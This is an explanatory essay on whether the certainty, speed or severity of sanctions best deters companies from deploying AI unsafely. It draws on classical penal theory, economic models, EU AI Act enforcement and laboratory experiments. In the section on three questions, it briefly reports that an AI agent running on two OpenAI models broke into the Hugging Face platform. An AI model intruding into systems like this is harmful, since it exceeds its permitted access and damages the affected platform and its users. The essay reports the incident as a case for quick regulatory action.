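# Speed, certainty and severity of sanctions as deterrents to unsafe AI deployment

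## What certainty, speed and severity mean, and why the question arises for AI

Deterrence means preventing violations through the threat or experience of sanctions. Governments rely on it to enforce most of the rules that bind companies, since regulators cannot monitor every firm constantly. They have begun to rely on it against unsafe AI deployment, which means releasing an AI system, or keeping it in use, without the safeguards that the law requires or that its known risks call for. To deter violations, a government has to decide how likely, quick and large its sanctions should be, and with limited staff it usually has to give up some of one to get more of another.

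Suppose a company releases a new model without the safety evaluation that the law requires. The evaluation would have delayed the launch by two months, and a rival was about to launch something similar. The release is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. The regulator can order the model off the market next week, or it can investigate in full and fine the company in three years. The fine might be very large, but by then the company will have earned money from the model for most of its useful life and replaced it with a newer one.

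The choice became a practical one in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). From that date the Commission could investigate providers of these models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

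### The terms, applied to the case

Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the one who received it, as when the regulator punishes the company and the company runs its evaluations from then on. General deterrence is the effect of a threat on everyone who might break the rules, as when rival companies hear of the case and run their own evaluations. One can occur without the other. The criminologist Daniel Nagin warns in *Deterrence* that the experience of punishment may make people offend more. There is some reason to expect general deterrence to work well for AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each of them will hear how the regulator treated the others.

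Sanctions can also reduce harm without deterring anybody. Once a company has withdrawn a model under an order, nobody can misuse it through the company's service, whatever the managers think of the order. Criminologists call this incapacitation, which means preventing harm by physically or legally stopping the conduct. Their standard example is the crime that a prisoner cannot commit while in prison. A withdrawal order can both deter, by costing the company revenue, and incapacitate, by ending the conduct, whereas a fine leaves the model running. Incapacitation is limited if the company has published the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), because other people already hold copies and an order to the company does not apply to them.

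Certainty is the probability that a regulator detects and sanctions a violation. Nagin treats it as the product of a series of conditional probabilities. In the example, the regulator has to learn that the evaluation is missing, open a case, prove the violation, win any appeal and collect the money. If each step succeeds four times out of five, only about a third of violations end in a paid fine. Nagin adds that equal improvements at different steps need not deter equally. For example, an arrested person can be disgraced and lose a job before any court has ruled, and something similar may happen to a company whose customers learn that it is under investigation.

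The certainty of a sanction depends largely on the regulator's information and staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are not sanctions, but they make it harder for a company to hide a missing evaluation.

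Severity is the size of the sanction once the regulator has imposed it. For a fine, this is the sum. For an order, it is everything the company loses by obeying. If a model brings in €5 million a day, an order that takes it off the market for sixty days costs the company as much as a €300 million fine. The quick option in the opening case may therefore be harsher than the slow one, and anyone who credits its effect to speed has to rule out that the company was reacting to the size of the loss.

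Speed is how soon a sanction follows a violation. Criminologists call it celerity, and Nagin also uses "immediacy". It is measured from the model's release, so an order that comes a week after the regulator discovers the violation may still come a year after the violation itself. The effect of delay depends on the sanction. Nagin notes that it is always better to postpone a fine, since the payer keeps the money for longer, while a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with. Delay makes an order to withdraw an AI model less severe, because models go out of date quickly and a company that has to withdraw one in three years' time may lose almost nothing.

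Economists combine certainty, speed and severity into an expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by its probability and reduced for the delay before the company pays. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If it has a 50% chance of escaping the fine, the expected penalty is €150 million. If it would also pay only after three years, and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the expected penalty falls by a quarter, to about €113 million.

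Two legal instruments come up often in the debate over speed. One is the interim measure, a binding order to stop or change conduct that an authority issues before it has finally decided whether the law was broken. The order issued next week would almost certainly be an interim measure, because the regulator is unlikely to have established within a week whether the law required this particular evaluation, or whether the company did an equivalent one under another name. Regulators will therefore issue some interim orders against companies that broke no rule.

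A periodic penalty payment accrues for each day a company fails to comply with an order. If the company in the example keeps its model online in defiance of the regulator, it owes more each day until it obeys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, caps such payments at 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly €1.4 million a day for the company with €10 billion a year. The cap applies to certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model, but not to models themselves.

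### Beccaria and Bentham on promptness

The scheme of certainty, severity and speed goes back to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who set it out in *Of Crimes and Punishments* in 1764. Harcourt (2013), in *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*, quotes the treatise's closing sentence, which requires punishment to be, among other things, "public, speedy, necessary". Beccaria gave two reasons for promptness. One is justice to the accused, who suffers from not knowing what will happen and often waits in a cell. The other, which concerns prevention, is that a short interval between crime and punishment leads people to see one as the cause and the other as its unavoidable effect. A late punishment still frightens those who watch it, but as a terrible spectacle that they no longer connect with the crime.

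Beccaria's argument for speed is a claim about how people learn. He thought most people act on the most immediate and familiar associations, while those "of greater understanding" can hold remote and complex ideas together and draw a conclusion from them. An AI company with a legal department, a risk register and a budget line for penalties looks much more like the second group. His argument is therefore fairly weak support for quick sanctions against companies, and anyone who wants them needs a different one.

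Beccaria also argued that certainty prevents crime better than severity does, because the hope of escaping punishment weakens the fear of even a terrible one. He thought a punishment need only exceed the expected gain from the crime, once the legislator has allowed for the chance of punishment and the loss of the gain itself. He called anything more "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished the quantity of a punishment from its value, which also depends on how certain it is and how soon it comes. The profit of an offence is usually more certain than the punishment and comes sooner. He concluded that a legislator must increase a punishment in proportion to its lack of certainty, and increase it further in proportion to its lack of "proximity". Bentham's *The Rationale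 of Punishment* gives the example of a crime that yields £10 and has a one in two chance of being punished. A £10 penalty weighs on the offender's mind like a certain loss of only £5, so the legislator has to raise it to £20 to match the profit.

Beccaria and Bentham both wanted punishment to come quickly, but their reasons lead to different advice when it cannot. Beccaria thought prompt punishment works by linking the offence and the penalty in people's minds. If so, a larger fine three years later does not restore the link that the delay has broken. Bentham thought offenders weigh the penalty against the gain, in which case a slow regulator can make up for delay by imposing larger fines. He also thought this reasoning fitted some offenders better than others, and he called the desire for money the passion "most given to calculation". His account therefore fits a company deciding on a launch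 date better than a person acting in anger.

Bentham also saw that a capped penalty fails once the profit from the crime exceeds the cap. Suppose our company gains €100 million by launching two months early and has a one in ten chance of being fined. Bentham's rule then calls for a fine of €1 billion, before any addition for delay. A legal ceiling of 3% of turnover limits the fine to €300 million, so the regulator has to get the rest of the deterrent from certainty or speed, or go without it.

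### Why "swift and certain" is two claims

Officials often conflate speed and certainty. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Department of Justice, recommends "swift and certain (but not necessarily severe) sanctions". The findings it cites concern the chance of being caught, and none of them isolates speed. Empirical studies in general include speed only occasionally, according to *Classical deterrence theory revisited* by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, and Nagin attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring it.

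An agency can act quickly but catch few offenders. Suppose ten companies skip the evaluation and a small agency happens to notice one of them, which it fines €300 million within the week. Each of the ten faced an expected penalty of €30 million. Now suppose the law requires every developer to file its evaluation report, so the missing reports expose all ten, but the fines take three years. Discounted at the same 10% a year, the expected penalty for each company is about €225 million. If skipping the evaluation was worth €100 million, only the slow agency would deter the companies. However, if a company skips the evaluation anyway, the slow agency leaves its model on the market for three years.

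Speed and certainty affect each other, which is one reason people confuse them. Bentham observed that delay weakens the impression of a punishment and also gives the offender "fresh chances of escape". Over time, staff who remember the launch decision leave, companies merge, and governments change the rules. Sometimes the law itself bars punishment after a delay. Under Article 75c of the amended AI Act, the AI Office can no longer fine the providers of the systems it supervises once five years have passed since the infringement, or since it ended if it was a continuing one. Researchers can detect this effect of speed on certainty only if they measure the two separately.

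People discussing AI policy already merge certainty and speed in the same way. Before the EU's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, summed up its message for Soares as "use the powers, actively and early". "Actively" is a request for certainty and "early" is a request for speed. The AI Office may have to choose between them, because it has only about 35 people on enforcement, by Touzet's estimate. Opening many cases would raise the chance that any given company faces one, while finishing two or three quickly would show other providers early on what the rules mean in practice.

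Swift-sanction programmes raise the same difficulty. They test supervised offenders often, which raises certainty, and punish each violation immediately but lightly, which raises speed and lowers severity. When such a programme works, researchers cannot tell from that result alone which change caused the success.

### Three questions for the evidence

The choice between the order next week and the fine in three years depends on three questions, and different kinds of study are relevant to each.

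- Does speed add deterrence when certainty and severity stay the same? A fair test needs two groups that face the same chance of the same sanction, one soon and one late. For a company that calculates as Bentham supposed, the gain should be about as large as the interest on the fine. A much larger effect would mean that something like Beccaria's association is at work, even in firms.
- Does severity add deterrence when certainty and speed stay the same? The case for very large fines depends on this. So does Bentham's remedy for slow enforcement, since a regulator cannot make up for delay with size if size has little effect.
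- What does speed achieve besides deterrence? A quick order can stop harm that a later fine can only punish. Shortly before the EU's powers began, as Soares reported, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. A fine three years later might make the next developer more careful, but only a measure taken within hours or days could have contained an intrusion of that kind while it was under way.

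## What economic models predict about fines, delay and detection

Bentham told legislators to weigh the profit of an offence against the value of its punishment. According to Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), economists did little with the idea for almost two centuries, until Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) turned it into a formal model. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. The model therefore needs no theory of criminal character, which makes it easy to apply to a company.

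### A worked example

For a company that cares only about its average profit, Becker's rule is short: violate if the gain exceeds the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. With the discount for delay, the company violates if

G > p × F ÷ (1 + r)^T

where G is the gain, p the probability of the fine, F its size, r the yearly return the company could earn on its money, and T the number of years before it pays. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

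Suppose a company releases an AI model without the safeguards that the law requires. This earns it €20 million a month more than complying would, or €240 million over the twelve months until a newer model replaces this one. The regulator has a 50% chance of catching the company, which would then pay a €500 million fine three years after the release. If the company can earn 15% a year on its money, the expected penalty is worth 0.5 × €500 million ÷ 1.15³, or about €164 million, at the time of release. The company can therefore expect to gain about €76 million by breaking the law. The table shows the effect of changing the sanction in several ways while everything else stays the same.

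| Sanction | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500m fine after three years, 50% chance | €240m | €164m | Yes |
| Same fine, paid after six months | €240m | €233m | Yes, just |
| Fine doubled to €1bn | €240m | €329m | No |
| Chance of being caught raised to 75% | €240m | €247m | No, just |
| Order to stop at month two, plus the late fine | €140m | €164m | No |
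| Order to stop at month two, no fine | €140m | €0 | Yes |

The table does not discount the gains, and the close results depend on this simplification. Discounting the gains at the same 15% would reduce €240 million to about €224 million, and the fine after six months would then deter. The results in the other rows would not change.

Even a regulator that managed to cut the delay from three years to six months would add only €69 million to the expected penalty. Speeding up a fine can only recover the lost interest, and a fine imposed on the day of release would have an expected value of just €250 million. At 15% a year, a delay of about five years halves the present value of a fine. Bentham's remedy would also work here, since raising the fine by 52%, to about €760 million, would offset the full three-year delay.

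Imposing a fine sooner adds more deterrence when the company has a shorter time horizon. A start-up that doubts it will exist in three years might discount the future at 40% a year. The expected value of the late fine falls to €91 million, and bringing it forward to six months adds €120 million instead of €69 million.

An order to stop the conduct reduces the expected gain in the inequality. If the regulator catches the company and stops the conduct after two months, the company loses the remaining ten months of extra revenue, or €200 million. Since the regulator catches the company half the time, the expected gain falls by €100 million. With the late fine still in place, the order has to arrive by about the end of the fourth month to deter the violation. If it arrived at the end of the fifth, the expected gain would be €170 million and the violation would be profitable again.

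However, an order removes only future gains. A company that receives the order at month two keeps the €40 million it has already earned, and a company that escapes detection keeps everything. Without a fine, even an order on the day after release would leave the shortcut worth trying, because the worst outcome is to earn nothing extra. An order that takes the whole model off the market is harsher because it also removes the revenue a compliant version would have earned, and that loss works like an immediate fine. An early order does reduce the late fine needed to deter the company, from about €730 million with no order to about €426 million with an order at month two.

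### Whether a large fine can replace detection

Doubling the fine has the same effect in the formula as doubling the chance of detection, but it costs the government less. Becker measured the loss to society as the harm from offences, plus the cost of catching and convicting offenders, plus the cost of punishing them. Inspectors and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If only the product of probability and fine matters, a government can keep halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine. Becker concluded that the loss is lowest when the probability is "arbitrarily close to zero" and the fine is high enough to make up for it. For the company in the example, a 1% chance of detection would call for a fine of about €36.5 billion.

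Attitudes to risk can strengthen this conclusion or reverse it. A 50% chance of losing €500 million and a 5% chance of losing €5 billion have the same average loss, but a risk-averse company will fear the second more. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) applies the same logic to prison, holding the expected sentence constant while varying its probability and length. If each extra year hurts more than the one before, the rare long sentence deters better and costs less in policing.

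Judges had long believed that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker showed that this holds in his model only if offenders enjoy risk. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that the belief may be mistaken, because the stronger effect of certainty found in many statistical studies could result from how researchers set up their equations. The paper quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether the threat is a one-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

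One reason to care that doesn't depend on a taste for risk is the informal cost of getting caught, which Nagin thinks may far exceed the legal penalty. If news of an investigation immediately cost the company in the example €160 million in departing customers, a 50% chance of detection would add €80 million to the expected penalty. The total would be €244 million, enough to deter the company with no change in the fine.

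Impatience also weakens harsher penalties as deterrents, but much more for prison than for fines. Extra years of prison come at the end of the sentence, and an offender who thinks little about the distant future gives them little weight. A company usually owes a fine as one sum, so doubling the fine doubles the expected penalty at any discount rate. Evidence that longer sentences deter poorly therefore does not by itself show that larger fines would also deter poorly.

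### Limits on the size of a fine

No regulator can impose a €36.5 billion fine on a company of ordinary size, most obviously because the law caps fines. If the €500 million fine is already the maximum, at 3% of turnover, the company has a turnover of about €16.7 billion and the regulator cannot impose the doubled fine in the table. The regulator would then need a 73% chance of catching the company to deter it with a fine three years later, or it would need an order.

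The company's assets also limit how much a fine can deter it. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment "judgment proof". Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

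The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. Suppose a start-up with €100 million in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only €1 million because it can't lose more than its assets. If a safeguard that removed the risk entirely cost €5 million, a purely profit-seeking owner would not buy it, even if the start-up were legally liable for all the damage. Large companies have the same problem when the potential damage exceeds their assets.

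Shavell found that a company's incentive to take care depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, so taking care only lowers its chance of paying. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so taking proper care removes the liability altogether. This stronger incentive leads companies to take proper care even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm they could cause. A duty to run a safety evaluation works like the negligence rule, because a company can avoid the fine completely by running the evaluation.

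Insurance only partly solves the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so many people would sensibly decline. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both. Either requirement may shut out companies with few assets, including some whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance also weakens the motive to take care if the insurer cannot observe what the company does. This is a serious worry for AI because insurers have little experience of judging safeguards.

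An order to stop can work as well against a start-up with no money as against a rich company, and the regulator can issue it before the catastrophe.

Even when a large fine is legal and the company can pay it, the fine may not deter worse offences if lesser ones carry the same penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, used the term marginal deterrence for the deterrent to committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, Stigler wrote, the thief "had just as well take $5,000". Similarly, if skipping the evaluation already brings the maximum fine, the company risks no larger fine by also ignoring a warning that the model helps people break into computer systems.

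Once the company has done enough to incur the maximum fine, the fine also gives it no reason to stop in month three instead of month twelve. A periodic penalty payment would give it one, because each extra day costs more money. The shortcut in the example brings in about €0.66 million a day. The EU's ceiling of 5% of average daily turnover, where it applies, would allow a penalty of about €2.3 million a day for a company of this size, which is enough to make stopping cheaper than continuing.

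Stigler noted that if the chance of conviction for one offence is p, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A company that skips four evaluations, with a 50% chance of being caught each time, has a 94% chance of being caught at least once. Stigler thought this gave criminals a strong reason to offend rarely and for large sums. A calculating company might likewise comply on minor releases and break the rules only for its most important launch, so penalties need to rise with the gain from the violation.

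Stigler observed that convicting innocent people also encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between offending and obeying. If compliant companies face a 10% chance of the €500 million fine, their expected penalty is about €33 million, and the extra expected penalty for breaking the rules falls from €164 million to roughly €130 million. Interim orders against companies that broke no rule weaken deterrence in the same way.

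### Delay when the sanction is an order

Delay always weakens a fine, but economists have no such general result for non-monetary sanctions. Discounting makes a delayed sanction a weaker deterrent, while the wish to get a sentence over with makes it a stronger one. Nagin adds that people serve most such sanctions over a period of time, which complicates the prediction further. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly people actually discount delayed punishment.

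The effect of delay on what an order costs a company depends on the order's terms. In the example, a permanent withdrawal costs €200 million at month two, €80 million at month eight and nothing after a year. A two-month suspension while the company runs the missing evaluation costs €40 million at either month two or month eight. If the model's revenue were growing, the later suspension would cost more, and a regulator interested only in deterrence might prefer to threaten that one. The company might welcome an early suspension if an unresolved case was keeping business customers or investors away.

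Withdrawal orders also cause a loss to society that fines do not. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer that leaves society no poorer, whereas the prisoner and the state both bear losses from prison that nobody receives as a benefit. A withdrawal order resembles prison in this respect, since the company loses revenue, its users lose a service, and no one else gains what they lose. A regulator therefore needs a reason to prefer an order to a fine, such as ongoing harm, and weighing that harm against the losses from a mistaken order is a separate problem.

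### Concentrating enforcement

The models so far use a fixed chance of detection. In practice it depends on how many other companies are breaking the rules, because a regulator can handle only so many cases at once. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, and Beau Kilmer built a model around this limit. Kleiman explained the model in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

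Al and Bob are both subject to a rule. Complying costs $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the authorities can punish one person per round. If only Al violates, he pays $15 for certain, so he would rather comply. If both violate, each has a one in two chance of being punished, for an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al moves first and can predict that Bob will violate if he does, so both violate every round, even though the authorities punish one of them each time.

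They can change this without more staff or higher penalties by announcing that, if both violate, they will punish Al. Al is now certain to pay $15 if he violates, so he complies. Bob is then the only possible violator and would also be certain to pay $15, so he complies too, and neither pays a penalty.

The AI example fits this pattern. Suppose two companies are each considering the €240 million shortcut and the regulator can pursue only one case. If both take it, each has a 50% chance of the late fine, an expected cost of €164 million, so the shortcut is profitable. If the regulator announces which company it will pursue first, that company faces a certain fine worth €329 million even after three years' delay, so it complies. The other company then faces the same certainty and also complies, although the fine is no larger and comes no sooner.

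The result holds only if the regulator learns of every violation, companies believe the regulator, and the fine can deter the company at the top of the list. A company that stood to gain €400 million would violate even if the regulator put it first, taking up the whole enforcement capacity and leaving its rival free to violate too. If the regulator put it second, the rival would comply and only one violation would remain. A regulator that wants general compliance may therefore do better to start with companies it can deter, although the case for starting with the most dangerous model may still be stronger.

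Kleiman also concluded from the model that more enforcement capacity can reduce punishment as well as violations, because authorities need not carry out a threat that people believe. He further concluded that a temporary increase in capacity can have lasting effects if it moves a group from mostly breaking the rules to mostly following them. *When Brute Force Fails* recommends concentrating enforcement by offence, offender, time and place, and telling potential offenders directly about the threat. Kleiman cited Hawaii's HOPE probation programme as proof that the principle works in practice. Researchers later tested this claim in randomised trials.

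When a regulator has limited capacity, faster cases also let it sanction more violations, an effect that discounting does not capture. Suppose a regulator has two case teams and companies commit four violations a year. If each case takes three years, the teams complete two cases every three years, and a violation has about a 17% chance of leading to a sanction. If each case takes six months, the teams complete four a year, enough to deal with every violation. Faster procedure raises certainty sixfold in this example, which has a far bigger effect than removing the interest companies gain by paying fines later. Some of this advantage would disappear if hurried cases failed more often in court.

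### Races between AI developers

A company's gain from a shortcut also depends on what its rivals do. The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy those who do well. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced their baseline model, in which developers race towards a large prize. Each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or ignores them, which costs nothing and moves it forward faster. A developer that wins by ignoring precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

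If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the probability of disaster is above 33%, because the extra speed no longer makes up for the risk. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes first and keeps the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the probability is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up racing unsafely although all of them would prefer a safe race. Below 33%, unsafe development is the better outcome in the model, which includes only the developers' own payoffs. Including harm to the public would lower that threshold.

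*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions to this race. A safe developer can slow down a rival that behaved unsafely in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. Sanctions strong enough to stop the unsafe developer favour safe behaviour throughout the middle range, even when they slow the punisher just as much. When the risk of disaster is low, sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppress risk-taking that the model treats as beneficial. Rewards for safe developers avoid this over-regulation, but in the middle range they usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than sanctions do.

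Han and colleagues also considered a regulator that sometimes detects unsafe developers and takes away what they earned in that round. Their conclusions stayed the same, because in a short race only speed matters. In their simulations the prize, spread over the race, is worth 100 per round, while the market income that developers share is worth 4 per round. Losing current income therefore matters little, but slowing a developer down changes who wins. This favours orders over modest fines. A fine large enough to take away the prize might also work, although the simulations did not include one. The model does not measure the effect of delay, because sanctions always arrive in the next round. It shows only that nobody can slow down a developer after the race is over.

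To avoid over-regulation, a government would need to know how risky a technology is before it has spread. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that avoids this problem. Developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct to each other, and only those that break a pledge are sanctioned, either by the other party or by an outside institution. Developers that refuse to pledge may take risks freely, but those willing to pledge stop behaving safely towards them, so the refusers have no careful rival to exploit. In the model, this reduces unsafe behaviour at intermediate levels of risk more than punishment alone does, and leaves low-risk innovation mostly untouched. The scheme relies on companies noticing quickly whether a rival has kept its word, which is hard when much safety work happens in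 private.

Later models drop the assumption that regulators always punish. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users, developers and regulators influence one another, and users can make their trust depend on the regulators' reputation. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), punishing unsafe developers lowers regulators' payoffs, but regulators receive a reward when they catch one, and commentators can investigate developers or regulators. The certainty of punishment then depends on whether regulators benefit from enforcement. Stigler made a similar complaint in 1970, that laws give agencies a mandate but often no good incentive to carry it out. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, and that it remains an open question which regulatory arrangements would best align companies'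 goals with safety. If several AI companies can prosper side by side, as they do today, losing a few months is less decisive than these models imply, and ordinary fines matter more.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with 338 people in pairs. Unsafe moves paid more in every round and advanced a player faster, but they also added to the player's private risk of a setback at the end, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For a player deciding on the next move, this risk resembles a late and uncertain penalty. Becker's rule predicts more caution as the risk rises, yet players with a 90% maximum chose unsafe moves no less often than players with a 60% maximum. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent making one in the previous round, and players who had fallen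 behind were also more inclined to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game adopt more extreme strategies than people do.

The players were individuals, the setback was not a legal sanction, and the researchers looked for the effect of rivals' moves only after their planned comparisons had failed. But if AI companies react to each other in the same way, speed has a further benefit that the expected-penalty formula omits. An order that stops an unsafe release within weeks may come before the company's rivals have responded with unsafe releases of their own, whereas a fine three years later comes after they have all responded.

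## Laboratory and survey experiments

Economic models predict that collecting a fine sooner adds to its deterrent effect only through the interest the offender would otherwise have earned, and they don't establish how delay affects suspensions and other non-monetary sanctions. Evidence from real enforcement rarely shows how much speed matters, because speed and certainty usually change together and researchers cannot tell whether potential offenders noticed the change. In a laboratory, researchers can change the speed alone and tell every participant the exact odds of being sanctioned.

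### A card game with delayed punishment

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, describe their study as the first controlled experiment on the swiftness of formal sanctions. They recruited 296 students and others at a Harvard laboratory. In each of 28 rounds, the computer drew one of 32 cards and the player guessed which it was. A correct guess earned 10 units, worth $1, and a wrong guess earned 4, so an honest player earned about 4.2 units a round on average.

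On four occasions the player could cheat by looking at the card first, which guaranteed the full 10 units. Every act of cheating triggered an "investigation" with a 25% chance of detecting it. A detected cheater paid a fine of 10 units and sat out one round, losing about another 4.2 units in earnings. Cheating therefore earned about 6.5 units on average (10 minus a quarter of 14.2), more than playing honestly. To give players a moral reason not to cheat, the researchers set up a $25 fund for Doctors Without Borders for each player and took out $5 whenever that player cheated. At the end of each session they donated what remained in the fund of one randomly chosen player.

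All four groups faced the same odds and the same punishment. They differed in how long a cheater waited to learn the result of the investigation, and in how long a detected cheater waited for the punishment.

| News of the result | Punishment | Participants | Chances used to cheat | Repeat cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same round | Next round | 66 | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| Same round | Three rounds after cheating | 85 | 53.2% | 25.2% |
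| Two rounds after cheating | Three rounds after cheating | 69 | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| Two rounds after cheating | Five rounds after cheating | 76 | 37.5% | 15.2% |

The first two rows appear to support Beccaria's view that prompt punishment deters better. People used 38% of their chances to cheat when punishment was immediate, and 53% when detected cheaters learned the outcome at once but were punished later. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.03). The extra wait lasted a few minutes at most, so interest cannot explain the gap.

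The last row does not fit this explanation, because the people who waited longest for both the news and the punishment cheated as little as those punished immediately. Repeat cheating, measured as a share of the chances left after a first offence, followed the same pattern.

The results fit neither standard theory. If people only discount future losses, delaying the punishment should have increased cheating whether the news came early or late. Delay increased cheating from 38% to 53% when the news came early, but reduced it from 50% to 37.5% when the news came late. If dread of the wait outweighs discounting, the people with the shortest wait should have cheated most, but they cheated less than two of the other three groups.

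Buckenmaier and colleagues conclude that punishment deters best when it is either swift or late and accompanied by the dread of uncertainty. Cheaters in the slowest group spent two rounds not knowing whether the investigation had found anything, and those detected then waited three more for the penalty. But delaying the news without further delaying the punishment did not reduce cheating, and the researchers also write that the delay of punishment was probably responsible for the deterrence, rather than its combination with uncertainty. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table, where punishment came late and people cheated most. The only theory they find compatible with their data is a recent one in which a fine can hurt least at some intermediate date, and they did not design the experiment to test it.

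There are other reasons for caution. The gap between the third group and the two that cheated least was only marginally significant. In separate analyses of men and women, the differences between groups were significant only for women. All participants received their money at the end of the session, so a "delayed" fine was only entered in an account later, and the suspension was the only part of the punishment that actually took effect later.

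The result is some evidence that promptness can matter more than the interest on a fine would explain, at least when the fine comes with a suspension. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that a well-chosen delay, with some uncertainty, might be the most efficient policy because immediate punishment is expensive. In support, they cite a 2016 experiment in which people complied more with tax rules when they had to wait for the result of an audit. But a long delay leaves an unsafe AI model in use, a harm that has no counterpart in a card game.

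Cheaters who had just been caught and punished were more likely to cheat at the next opportunity than those who had escaped. Detection was random, so the two groups should not have differed much in character. Buckenmaier and colleagues think the punished players were trying to win back what they had lost. An AI company might react the same way if a fine left it short of money and rushing out another release was the quickest way to recover.

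### Surveys on the timing of punishment

Criminologists have more often studied timing by asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of the sanction predicted whether students said they would offend, but its speed did not. Certainty was a far more robust deterrent than severity, and severity mattered less to students who focused more on the present. The non-legal consequences of a conviction, such as other people's reactions, deterred at least as much as the legal ones.

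A null result from 252 students does not prove that the speed of punishment has no effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that swiftness matters. Dušek and Traxler (2024), who surveyed experts as part of their work on speeding tickets, describe the belief that it does as widely held.

One reason to expect an effect is that some people give the future little weight. In *Time and Punishment* (2004), Nagin and Pogarsky distinguished discounting, which is considering a future consequence but giving it less weight, from poor impulse control, which is not considering it at all. Among 6,504 adolescents in a national survey, discounting was the better predictor of self-reported property offences, and only poor impulse control predicted self-reported violence.

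The adolescents did not face sanctions at different speeds, so the study cannot show that faster punishment would have deterred them. It does suggest that the effect of speed on unsafe deployment should depend on how heavily developers discount future consequences, because skipping a safety evaluation to launch early is a planned offence for gain, much closer to theft than to a fight.

The expected-penalty formula assumes that each year of delay reduces a fine's weight by the same proportion. Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss argue in *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence* that people may instead discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gently later. Suppose a founder divides a fine by one plus the number of years until payment. A €500 million fine then weighs as much as €333 million after six months, €125 million after three years and €111 million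 after three and a half. Shortening the delay from three and a half years to three adds only €14 million to the fine's weight, while removing a six-month delay adds €167 million. A regulator would therefore deter such a founder little more by making slow cases slightly faster. For a finance department that applies a fixed annual rate, cutting six months would increase the fine's weight by the same proportion in both cases.

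Buckenmaier and colleagues point out that people consistently discount losses less than gains, and that studies disagree on whether the rate for losses is positive, zero or negative. A negative rate would mean that people prefer to suffer a loss sooner.

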